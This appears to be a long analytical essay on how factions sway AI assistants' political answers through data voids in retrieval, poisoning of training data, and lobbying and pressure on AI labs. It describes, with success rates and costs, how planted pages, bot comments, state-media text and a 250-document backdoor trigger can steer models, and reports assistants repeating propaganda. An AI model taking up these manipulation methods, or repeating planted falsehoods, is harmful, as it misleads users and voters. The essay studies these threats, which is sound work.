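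One of the false claims was about the Epstein files, which the press had covered heavily. The page for that claim appeared in 11.1% of answers, below the average, as the model predicts, but a single page is very little evidence.

### Russian material in assistants' answers

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suggested that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with falsehoods that AI companies might train on or assistants might retrieve.

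Alyukov and colleagues found little support for this theory in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 prompts about Russian claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland to get 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% (34 answers) cited a Pravda site. The researchers reasoned that successful grooming would make Pravda sites appear in answers to many kinds of prompt. Instead, 14 of the 34 answers came from NewsGuard's own very specific prompts, and the other 20 from prompts that closely matched particular Pravda stories. None came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims.

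This is good evidence that publishing more did not help the network where other people had already written about a claim. It is weaker evidence about intent, because a propagandist who deliberately chose claims nobody else had covered would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. Either way, a faction gains far more from an additional article on an uncovered claim than from one on a well-covered claim.

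The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found Russian sources more often. For *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of 300 answers, 18% cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The share citing such sources rose from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Some of these citations may be reasonable, as when an answer about peace talks quotes the Russian government. But a faction that can influence how people phrase a question may benefit even where coverage is plentiful.

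The highest rates come from a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit. The questions covered topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that, in 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims, Claude repeated the claim 70% of the time and Mistral 71%. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russian state media and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight replies ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

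*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, which NPR published in August 2026, is more reassuring. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked six chatbots two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots left false claims entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and Bing's failed to debunk most of the narratives.

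### Why the tests give such different rates

| Test | Questions | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | Three widely debunked claims and ten narrower ones | Answers that supported the false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine, in neutral, biased and hostile wording | Answers that cited a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| NPR | Recent false narratives that NewsGuard had checked | Answers that did not fully debunk the narrative | About 25% |
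| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Answers that repeated the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

Much of the gap between GDI and the others comes from which answers the researchers counted. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude did so in 28%. As shares of all 128 answers, those figures are about 34% and 20%, which is much closer to the failure rate NPR found.

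The choice of questions can account for much of the rest. Suppose that an assistant repeats false claims in 70% of its answers about data voids and 5% of its other answers. The same assistant would have a rate of 70% on a test made up entirely of questions about data voids, but 18% on a test where they were one question in five. The researchers also tested different models, in some cases more than a year apart.

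None of these rates measures how often ordinary users encounter Russian claims, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of users' questions fall into voids. Google told NPR that the questions in its test were rare. That may be true, but a faction can make a rare question common for a few days by priming people to ask it.

### A false video and a day without a rebuttal

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. More than 850,000 people saw it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*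 recounts that the next morning Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated the accusation to users who asked about it. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation.

The video prompted people to ask a question that no reliable page yet answered, so it both created the void and sent people to it. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) soon labelled the video a fake, on 21 October. But a rebuttal can reach only people who ask after it appears. If half of those who ever ask about a video do so on the first day, even a perfect correction on the second day comes too late for them.

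Assistants do not always use a fact-check after it is published. According to the German broadcaster DW, chatbots are more likely to make mistakes about false reports that have just begun to spread, and they usually find the fact-checks later. But when the British charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims before and after publishing its own fact-checks of them, it received misinformation both times.

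The Council on Foreign Relations considers it unclear whether Storm-1516 targeted chatbots or merely benefited from them. This campaign probably reached far more people through X than through chatbots. Even so, the chatbots' answers gave it extra reach without extra effort, since the group would have run the campaign anyway.

### Getting text into training data

Factions also compete, more slowly, over what a model learns in training. Text that influences a model during training can affect its answers until the lab replaces the model, even when the assistant does not search the web. The text can have this effect only if the lab collects it and keeps it in the training data.

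Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for comments that an automated program posts on other people's websites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

- The page must take comments. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from a large public web crawl.
- The software that turns web pages into plain text must capture the comment. It captured 71.9% of the comments that the researchers inserted into copies of real pages.
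- The page must survive filtering. Basic rules on matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder. Together the filters kept 5.5%.

The chance that an attempt succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

or about one attempt in 750. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the pages in a crawl would exceed the whole of Wikipedia's share of one recent training collection, which is 0.067%. But an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to achieve that. A more practical attacker would choose only pages that take comments, which raises the chance to about 4% per attempt. Spam protection would lower it again, and Graf and colleagues did not test that because they posted nothing on live sites. Their estimate also depends on one set of filters, and commercial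 labs may use stricter ones.

They then trained models of five sizes on text with small amounts of planted material favouring one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Each model next went through instruction tuning, in which it learned to answer users from example conversations. None of those examples contained planted material. The table gives the results when planted text made up 0.1% of the original training data. The gain is the percentage-point increase in how often the model preferred the wording that favoured the planted company.

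| Model size (parameters) | Gain before instruction tuning | Gain after | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Later training therefore removed more than 85% of the effect in the two largest models. With less planted text, it removed a somewhat smaller share. At 0.001%, the largest model kept 2.3 of its original 11.2 points, or about a fifth. Planted text written as ordinary prose, without question and answer labels, had no remaining effect on the largest model. Commercial models are far larger than any of these and go through much more later training, so they may keep even less, but nobody has run this experiment on one.

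A faction would struggle to reach even the smallest amount in the experiment. In a collection of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), 0.001% is 150 million tokens, or about three million comments of the length Graf and colleagues used. At a success rate of 0.13%, that would take more than two billion attempts. An attacker who chose only pages with comment sections would still need about 76 million attempts.

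### Why 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor

Graf and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues, which reports that about 250 planted documents could give a model of any size a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker could get 250 documents into the training data by posting on 100,000 to a million pages, which automated software could do.

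Souly and colleagues' result does not mean that 250 documents could change a model's views on immigration, because they would compete with millions of others on the subject. A trigger is usually a string of text that appears nowhere else in the training data, so the model learns about it only from the planted documents. In effect, the attacker has created a data void inside the training data. The result is more relevant to an invented term or an unknown candidate, although a model's opinion of a candidate is different from a triggered behaviour.

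Campaigns that recruit many real people are the most likely to reach the necessary volume. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, describe apps that send supporters AI-written posts, each worded differently, to publish from their own accounts. They argue that such posts could gradually skew the data that labs collect. They cite an experiment in which replacing 0.001% of the training text on medicine with misinformation made a model's answers measurably more harmful, but they offer no measurement for political subjects.

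### State media and the language of the question

Governments that control their national press already publish on this scale. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64% of documents in a large collection of Chinese training text shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a lab that blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

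To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues gave the open model Llama 2 extra training on Chinese documents, followed by standard later training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model in almost 80% of comparisons. State-controlled articles that the government had not scripted had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model called it an autocratic country, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy.

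The effect survived later training here, whereas most of it disappeared in Graf and colleagues' larger models. One likely reason is that the scripted articles were concentrated in a short period of extra training instead of scattered through a huge collection. Another likely reason is that the later training was in English, while the effect was strongest for questions asked in Chinese. A lab that does most of its later training in English may leave what a model learned in other languages largely intact.

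Commercial models differ by language in the same direction. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their borders, models also tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. These comparisons cannot prove that state media caused the difference, since people who write in a country's language may simply think better of its government. The experiment with Llama 2 makes state media a plausible cause of at least part of the difference.

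A government cannot assume that more training text in its language will produce a friendlier model. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four open models that had the same base but were then trained further for different language communities. On contested claims about the war in Ukraine, the model adapted for Ukrainian was the weakest at resisting Russian disinformation in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian rejected it most strongly.

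A side's share of training data can also grow because its rivals withdraw. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, compared pages from state-funded outlets under government control with pages from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In English web crawls, the controlled outlets' share of these pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last sharp rise, from about 60%, happened mainly because independent publishers blocked crawlers. If the controlled outlets published no more than before, the independent ones must have withdrawn almost nine-tenths of their pages. State-funded outlets of both kinds made up only about 0.2% of all English pages in 2025, so the 93% is less alarming than it sounds. These figures classify outlets by their status in 2025. Under the 2022 classifications, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

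In smaller languages, state media make up much more of the available text. They supplied 17.8% of all web pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, and controlled outlets published more than half of those pages in both languages. Assistants that search in these languages will also find fewer alternatives. Li and colleagues asked models about disputed territories and found that retrieved articles from one country's state media moved the models' answers towards that country's claims. Articles in English, which governments write mainly for foreigners, had the strongest effect.

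### Choosing between retrieval and training

Retrieval is much faster than training. In Caucus AI's test, new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer within minutes, and the Talarico video took less than a day. Text meant for training has no effect until a new model comes out, which can easily take longer than an election campaign.

A faction can lose its gains from retrieval just as quickly, as happened with most of the Ballot Brief's citations in ChatGPT. Gains from training last as long as the model stays in use. They may also carry over to the next model if the pages are still online when the lab collects new data, though the lab may change its filters.

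A faction also has a much better chance of success with retrieval than with training data. A planted page about a topic with little other coverage appeared in 42% of answers once search engines could find it, while a planted comment had a 0.13% chance of even entering the training data. The comparison is rough, because a comment is easier to produce than a page, and a faction can publish a page on its own site without relying on a comment section. But a faction can check whether retrieval worked by asking the assistant and looking at the citations, whereas it cannot tell whether its text caused a new model to lean its way.

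The same lack of visibility makes influence through training harder for a rival to contest. An opponent who sees a misleading page in an assistant's citations can publish a reply or complain to the lab, but one who suspects that text has influenced a model in training has nothing specific to answer and usually has to wait for the next model. Publishing accurate material still helps in the long run. NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others found that fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about false claims. Labs can also filter the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one developer used lists of known disinformation sites and filtered Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law punishes people who contradict the state on some subjects.

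A campaign with an election in November should therefore put nearly all its effort into retrieval. If it publishes good pages for that purpose, labs may later train on them without further work by the campaign. Influencing training is more realistic for governments and other large institutions that publish for years anyway. They have the best chance in languages with little other text, where a few outlets can supply a large share of the training text and few independent publishers contradict them.

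## Pressure on the companies that set the rules

A faction can also try to change an assistant's answers by persuading or threatening the lab. A new system prompt can affect every reply from the day the lab installs it, while a planted page affects answers to only a few questions. In July 2025 a user of X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates" instead, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* Musk could order the change because he controls the company, whereas anyone else has to give a lab a reason to make one.

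### Three models of lobbying

Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, treats politics as a competition between groups that pressure a government. A group's influence depends on how its pressure compares with that of other groups, so two groups that both press harder may spend more without changing the policy. If a policy's victims lose more than its beneficiaries gain, the victims have more reason to press.

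For example, a slanted answer might be worth $10 million to one faction and cost its rival $10 million. With equal stakes and r = 1, Tullock's formula gives each side half of the answers. If the slant also costs misled users $4 million and they join the rival's side, the stakes become $10 million against $14 million, and the first faction's share falls to 42%. But users seldom know that an answer has misled them, and each loses too little to organise, so a lab will rarely hear from them.

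In *Protection for Sale* (1994), Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman modelled a government that cares about both public welfare and payments from interest groups. Each group offers a payment that depends on the policy the government chooses, so a group that gets nothing can keep its money, unlike a faction that has already paid for forty articles.

A lab might put the cost of a slanted answer at $5 million, counting lost trust and its own wish to be accurate. The slant is worth $8 million to faction A and would cost faction B $8 million. If only A makes an offer, it can get the slanted answer for slightly more than $5 million. If B can make an offer too, B has to pay about $3 million to keep the answer accurate, because A's best offer would leave the lab $3 million better off. The lab then earns about $3 million without changing its answer. If the lab put the cost of the slant above $8 million,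 A could not make a worthwhile offer and B would pay nothing. A lab can therefore profit from seeming open to persuasion. The payment could also be a government contract or a dropped lawsuit.

David Austen-Smith and John Wright argued in *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994) that groups lobby legislators who already agree with them because they expect their opponents to lobby the same legislators. They tested this on the Senate's 1987 fight over Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court. A group can respond this way only if it knows what its opponents are doing. American lobbyists must register when they approach Congress, but nobody has to register a private letter to an AI lab, so a faction with good contacts at the lab may meet no opposition.

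Langtry adds the possibility of deals. In his model, a government facing many interest groups gives way on the policies that do the least harm and uses the contributions it gets in return to win its other fights. His example is the Obama administration, which dropped a plan to allow cheaper imported medicines while the drug industry paid for advertising in support of the health care bill. A lab under pressure from many sides could similarly concede something minor to one critic and save its effort for more important disputes.

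### What it would cost to capture the labs

In *Handcuffs for the grabbing hand?*, Besley and Prat (2006) ask when a government can keep bad news out of the press by paying media outlets. If all the other outlets take the money, one that refuses has the story to itself and gains their readers. The government must therefore pay every outlet what it would earn as the only one to publish the story, so the total rises with the number of independent outlets.

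The same reasoning can be applied to labs, using invented amounts. Some users want candid answers about the government, and the labs that provide them earn a total of $120 million a year from these users. Favourable answers from every assistant are worth $300 million to the government. If there is only one lab, the government can pay it $120 million and come out ahead. If there are four and all give candid answers, each earns $30 million from these users. An offer of $40 million to each would fail, because if three accepted, the fourth could refuse and earn the whole $120 million. The government would have to pay each lab $120 million, or $480 million in total, which is more than the $300 million it would gain.

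The analogy with newspapers fails because one honest newspaper can inform a whole country once others repeat its story, while an honest assistant mostly informs its own users. A government can therefore gain by capturing only some of the labs. If the four labs have equal numbers of users and most users don't switch, each captured lab is worth $75 million to the government. A lab that refused would share the $120 million with the other honest labs, so the government has to pay more per lab as more of them give in.

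| Labs captured | Payment to each ($ million) | Total cost | Value to the government | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 150 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 | 180 | 225 | 45 |
| 4 | 120 | 480 | 300 | −180 |

The government does best by capturing two labs. Competition makes full capture too expensive, but half of the public still gets slanted answers.

Labs are also not fully independent of one another. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, offers a chatbot called Truth Search that relies on Perplexity. In a Brookings test, Truth Search cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets, yet its answers to political quizzes placed it on the left. Anyone who changed Perplexity's answers would probably change Truth Search's too. Assistants from different labs also draw on many of the same web pages, so a faction that influences those pages can affect several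 assistants without approaching any lab.

Having many labs helps least against a government that uses threats. If a regulator can credibly threaten each lab with a loss of $130 million, even a lab that expected to be the only honest one would give in, since honesty would bring it just $120 million. Threatening four labs takes the regulator about as much effort as threatening one, and if they all comply, it never has to carry out the threat. With more labs, it is more likely that one will sue, and a ruling in its favour would protect the rest. But that lab bears the cost and risk alone, so each has a reason to wait for another to sue.

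### The federal government as a customer

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that limits which language models federal agencies may buy. The models must be truthful on factual questions and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet this last requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt. A vendor that breaks the contract and fails to correct the problem must pay for removing its model.

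The order applies only to government purchases, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had recently won Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told the journalist Kevin Roose that the order looked like unconstitutional pressure on speech but might go unchallenged. Roose points out in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* that a company may find it easier to give in than to fight.

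The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of how the model works, and for a way to report biased output. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls this guidance relatively limited because it mainly requires information and does not rule out any particular model. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

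The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, then wrote a standard clause for AI purchases. It published a strict draft in March 2026 and softened it twice.

| Version | Neutrality | Suspension | Cost to the vendor if the contract ends for non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| March draft | No favouring of "dogmas" such as DEI; no intentional partisan judgements | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Reasonable removal costs, with no limit |
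| June revision | Neutrality duty kept, mention of DEI removed | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Limited, and only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem |
| Final clause | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective | At any time | At most 25% of the value of the affected order |

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the president's order in leaving out the exception for partisan judgements that users can see. It also barred an assistant from refusing a government request on the basis of its maker's policies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) attributes the June changes to heavy opposition from industry.

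More than 75 comments followed over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir asked the GSA to withdraw the clause. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia feared that the clause would shut out freely available models. A trade coalition said that contractors generally could not guarantee a model's neutrality.

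The companies got much of what they wanted. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the GSA dropped the ban on partisan judgements and most references to "unbiased AI principles" from the final version, which took effect on 19 October. This fits Becker's account, since companies have more reason to resist a rule that is costly to follow. But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend them whenever it likes. A vendor that cannot tell which answers might lead to a suspension has a reason to avoid any that could annoy officials.

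### Letters, lawsuits and bias audits

Officials can also put pressure on labs that sell nothing to the government. In March 2025 Representative Jim Jordan, a Republican, subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI systems. That July Andrew Bailey, Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that this might be consumer fraud and demanded "all documents" about how the companies suppress or down-rank material, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*.

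Legal experts thought his case was weak. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not use their regulatory powers to coerce private companies into punishing speech. But Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Platformer that winning in court is often not the main purpose of such letters. The documents might contain embarrassing messages from employees, which officials could publish and use to demand changes.

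In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a similar theory for the whole country. It argued that a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its assistant's output to pursue "undisclosed ideological objectives" (FTC, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI 'Ideological Bias' Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026) reports that opponents called the proposal unconstitutional regulation of speech. One of them, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), wrote in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The EFF's response is an example of counteractive lobbying, which the FTC made easier by publishing the proposal and inviting comments.

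The New Republic (2026), which opposes the FTC's proposed policy, examined the proposal's footnotes and found that the only example of a company that might be tempted to distort its output relied on a news story about an Anthropic employee. Musk's xAI appeared once, as an example of how companies advertise accuracy, although its Grok 4 model had searched for Musk's own posts before answering controversial questions. This is a fair reason to doubt that the FTC would apply its policy evenly, but the principle could be applied to Grok as easily as to Claude.

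Advocacy groups supply examples of bias for officials to cite. Fox News describes several such examples from the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press. In January 2026 the group reported that ChatGPT had denied the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. This was a serious error, but a model could make it without any political bias if its training data ended before his death.

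Fox News also asked three chatbots for the latest news about Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Maine. It criticised them for largely ignoring its own report on his offensive Reddit posts. All three mentioned his past online activity, though vaguely or with less damaging examples. A single question cannot show whether a chatbot favours Democrats or merely ranks older pages above new ones. A better audit would ask the same questions about many candidates from both parties. But a poor audit takes almost no effort, and a lab may still have to respond to it publicly.

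People can also gain influence through private lawsuits. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025 because its assistant had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. In Langtry's terms, this may have been a small concession that spared Meta a longer fight.

The New Republic reports that the federal government stopped using Anthropic's products after the company refused a demand from the Pentagon. A federal judge called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and the two sides later reached an agreement. The dispute showed other labs that they could lose government business by refusing a demand, and that a court might take their side, although it was not about Claude's political answers.

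Democratic officials have also pressured labs, though the best-known cases concern accuracy, discrimination and safety more than ideology. In August 2024 five secretaries of state, most of them Democrats, wrote to Musk because Grok had given wrong ballot deadlines after Joe Biden left the presidential race. The pressure soon made Grok more accurate by getting it to direct users with election questions to Vote.gov, an official site.

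Colorado's Democratic legislature passed a law against discrimination by AI systems. The FTC says the law appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output. After xAI sued and the Justice Department joined its side, the legislature replaced the law's discrimination protections with disclosure requirements in May 2026. In November Letitia James, New York's Democratic attorney general, set up a unit to enforce AI safety laws. The unit gives her office more capacity to investigate labs, though its stated purpose is not political balance.

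Democrats have also been accused of applying the kind of pressure that Republicans now apply. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, Missouri and other plaintiffs accused the Biden administration of pressing social networks to remove posts about vaccines and elections. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it did not decide how far officials may go in pressuring companies. Democrats may complain less about assistants' political answers partly because most assistants already lean their way.

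### Whether the assistants moved

Brookings, a Washington think tank, tested seven chatbots in 2025 with the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements about social and economic issues, and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. The researchers asked each question three times in new chats and compared the results with those the researcher David Rozado published in 2024. The mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered. Only Grok had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass, but its answers to the Pew quiz still placed it in the "establishment liberal" category.

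These quizzes are a crude measure, as Brookings acknowledges, because few people ask an assistant to agree or disagree with a list of statements. They also cannot determine the political leaning of an assistant that declines to answer. Gemini refused consistently, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it. If a lab responded to pressure by making its assistant more reticent, the quizzes would therefore not show a political shift, although users would notice the difference. The tests do not show why Anthropic made the change. The researchers ran them before the March 2026 deadline for agencies to adopt the new purchasing rules, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of those rules.

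The New Republic describes a June 2026 test by The Washington Post in which most chatbots' answers still tilted left. Gemini was the exception and presented both sides far more often than the others. The Post and Brookings used different methods, so their results cannot show whether the lean had shrunk.

Labs may also find it hard to do what their critics want. In May 2025 researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth published a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated chatbots' political answers. The raters judged xAI's models the second most left-leaning among those of eight companies, despite Musk's wishes. Musk has complained that the bias is hard to remove because there is so much "woke" material online. Gab, a conservative social network, made its chatbot Arya consistently conservative, but the chatbot became less reliable. Arya answered 42.5% of the questions differently when Brookings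 repeated them, and it sometimes garbled its words.

Companies have changed their policies more visibly than their assistants' answers. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025 after years of conservative complaints. When it released Llama 4 that April, it advertised a political lean "comparable to Grok". Yet Brookings tested Llama and found no significant move to the right. Announcing a change may be enough to satisfy some critics, because few of them can measure whether the answers have changed.

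### Whether the side with more money wins

Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success, and on most of the issues policy did not change. Some of their explanations for these findings apply better to AI labs than others do.

One explanation is that rich and poor groups often work on the same side, which evens out resources between the sides. This is probably true of disputes over AI too. The digital rights groups that opposed the FTC's proposal have small budgets, but large AI companies would also benefit if the FTC withdrew it.

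Laws are also somewhat protected from pressure because they are hard to change. A bill needs the support of many people, and existing law already reflects the influence of groups that won earlier fights. A lab has much less of this protection, because a few employees can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. The views a model absorbed from its training data are harder to shift, as Musk found.

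Opponents also respond to each other's spending, which can hide the effect of money. If two factions with equal stakes always match each other's budgets, each wins half the time whether they spend $10,000 or $10 million, and a researcher comparing budgets with results would find no link. But at r = 1, a faction that halved its spending while its rival did not would win only a third of the time. A weak link in the data therefore does not mean that a faction can safely stop spending, or that money would be as harmless at a lab, where rivals often cannot see the spending they need to match.

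Attention is scarce in Washington, but a group with a small budget can sometimes get it with a striking example. The same is probably true of AI labs, which may respond faster to a screenshot of one bad answer than to months of paid lobbying.

The power to investigate or to cancel a contract can also matter more than money. Bailey's letters cost Missouri very little and would not appear in any comparison of lobbying budgets. Because such powers change hands at elections, a lab that adjusts its assistant to please one administration may have to adjust it again for the next, and each change would give the other side a new reason to complain.

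## Source diversity and rules for combining sources

An obvious remedy for slanted answers is to have the assistant draw on more varied sources, which could mean reading more pages, reading pages from more owners, or guaranteeing some pages from each side. A lab can adopt any of these policies without the others. Nine pages may all belong to one owner, nine owners may all support the same faction, and an assistant that reads both sides may read only one page from each.

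### When more pages make money count for more

Suppose faction 1 outspends faction 2 by two to one and r is 1, so each page an assistant retrieves favours faction 1 with probability 2/3. If the assistant reads one page and repeats its conclusion, faction 1 gets 67% of the answers. If it reads nine pages and follows the majority, faction 1 gets 86%, because faction 2 now needs at least five favourable pages instead of one. The table gives the results for other numbers of pages. Its last column shows the value of r at which Tullock's formula would give faction 1 the same share as the majority rule, with the same two-to-one spending.

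| Pages read | Faction 1's share if the answer follows the majority | Faction 1's average share if the answer reports how the pages divide | Equivalent r under the majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 74% | 67% | 1.5 |
| 9 | 86% | 67% | 2.6 |
| 25 | 96% | 67% | 4.5 |

Reading more pages therefore makes the contest more decisive under a majority rule. If the assistant instead reports how its sources divide, faction 1's average share stays at 67%, and extra pages only make the replies more consistent. The share typically differs from that average by 47 percentage points with one page and by 16 with nine.

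The majority rule also encourages spending. Factions with equal stakes would each spend 25% of their stake if the assistant read one page and 37.5% if it read three. With nine pages, each would have to spend 62% of its stake to win half the answers and would lose money, so no fixed pair of budgets is stable.

The same arithmetic can favour the truth. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, holds that a majority of independent jurors is more reliable than one juror if each is right more often than not. If two thirds of pages lean one way because of good evidence, following the majority makes the assistant more accurate. The rule amplifies the pages' lean whether evidence or money caused it. In either case, the effect is weaker when pages copy one another, since nine copies of one press release contain no more information than the original.

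### How concentrated the sources are

Assistants read several pages for each answer, but across many answers they return to the same sites. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that the 20 most cited news sources received 67.3% of news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that the top 20 domains among sites of all kinds supplied from 20.5% of citations on DeepSeek to 70.8% on Wenxin, an assistant from the Chinese company Baidu.

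Researchers often measure how concentrated citations are with the Gini index, which is 0 if every site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a few sites get nearly all of them. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the index ranged from 0.49 for Copilot to 0.65 for ChatGPT. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) reports an average of 0.715 for commercial subjects such as telecommunications and sporting goods. A higher index doesn't always mean that the top sites get a larger share of citations. In the study of news sources, Perplexity had a higher index than Google even though its top 20 sources got a smaller share, because it also cited many sites only once or twice.

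Search results were already concentrated on certain sites before AI assistants. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines spread their citations slightly more evenly over domains than conventional ones do. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* found that generative systems also draw more on less popular sites, with 81 to 86% of their sites among the million most popular, compared with 89% in ordinary results. Fewer than half of the links in AI Overviews matched the top ten ordinary results.

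A faction can therefore try to influence one of the few sites that assistants cite constantly, or publish its own site and hope to be among the many they cite occasionally. Reading more pages gives an assistant little protection against either approach, because a larger selection still includes the constantly cited sites and has more room for the others.

### When one operator can pose as many

Using pages from more owners would help if a lab could tell who the owners were. A lab that treats each domain as a separate owner would have counted the network of 37 sites as 37 owners.

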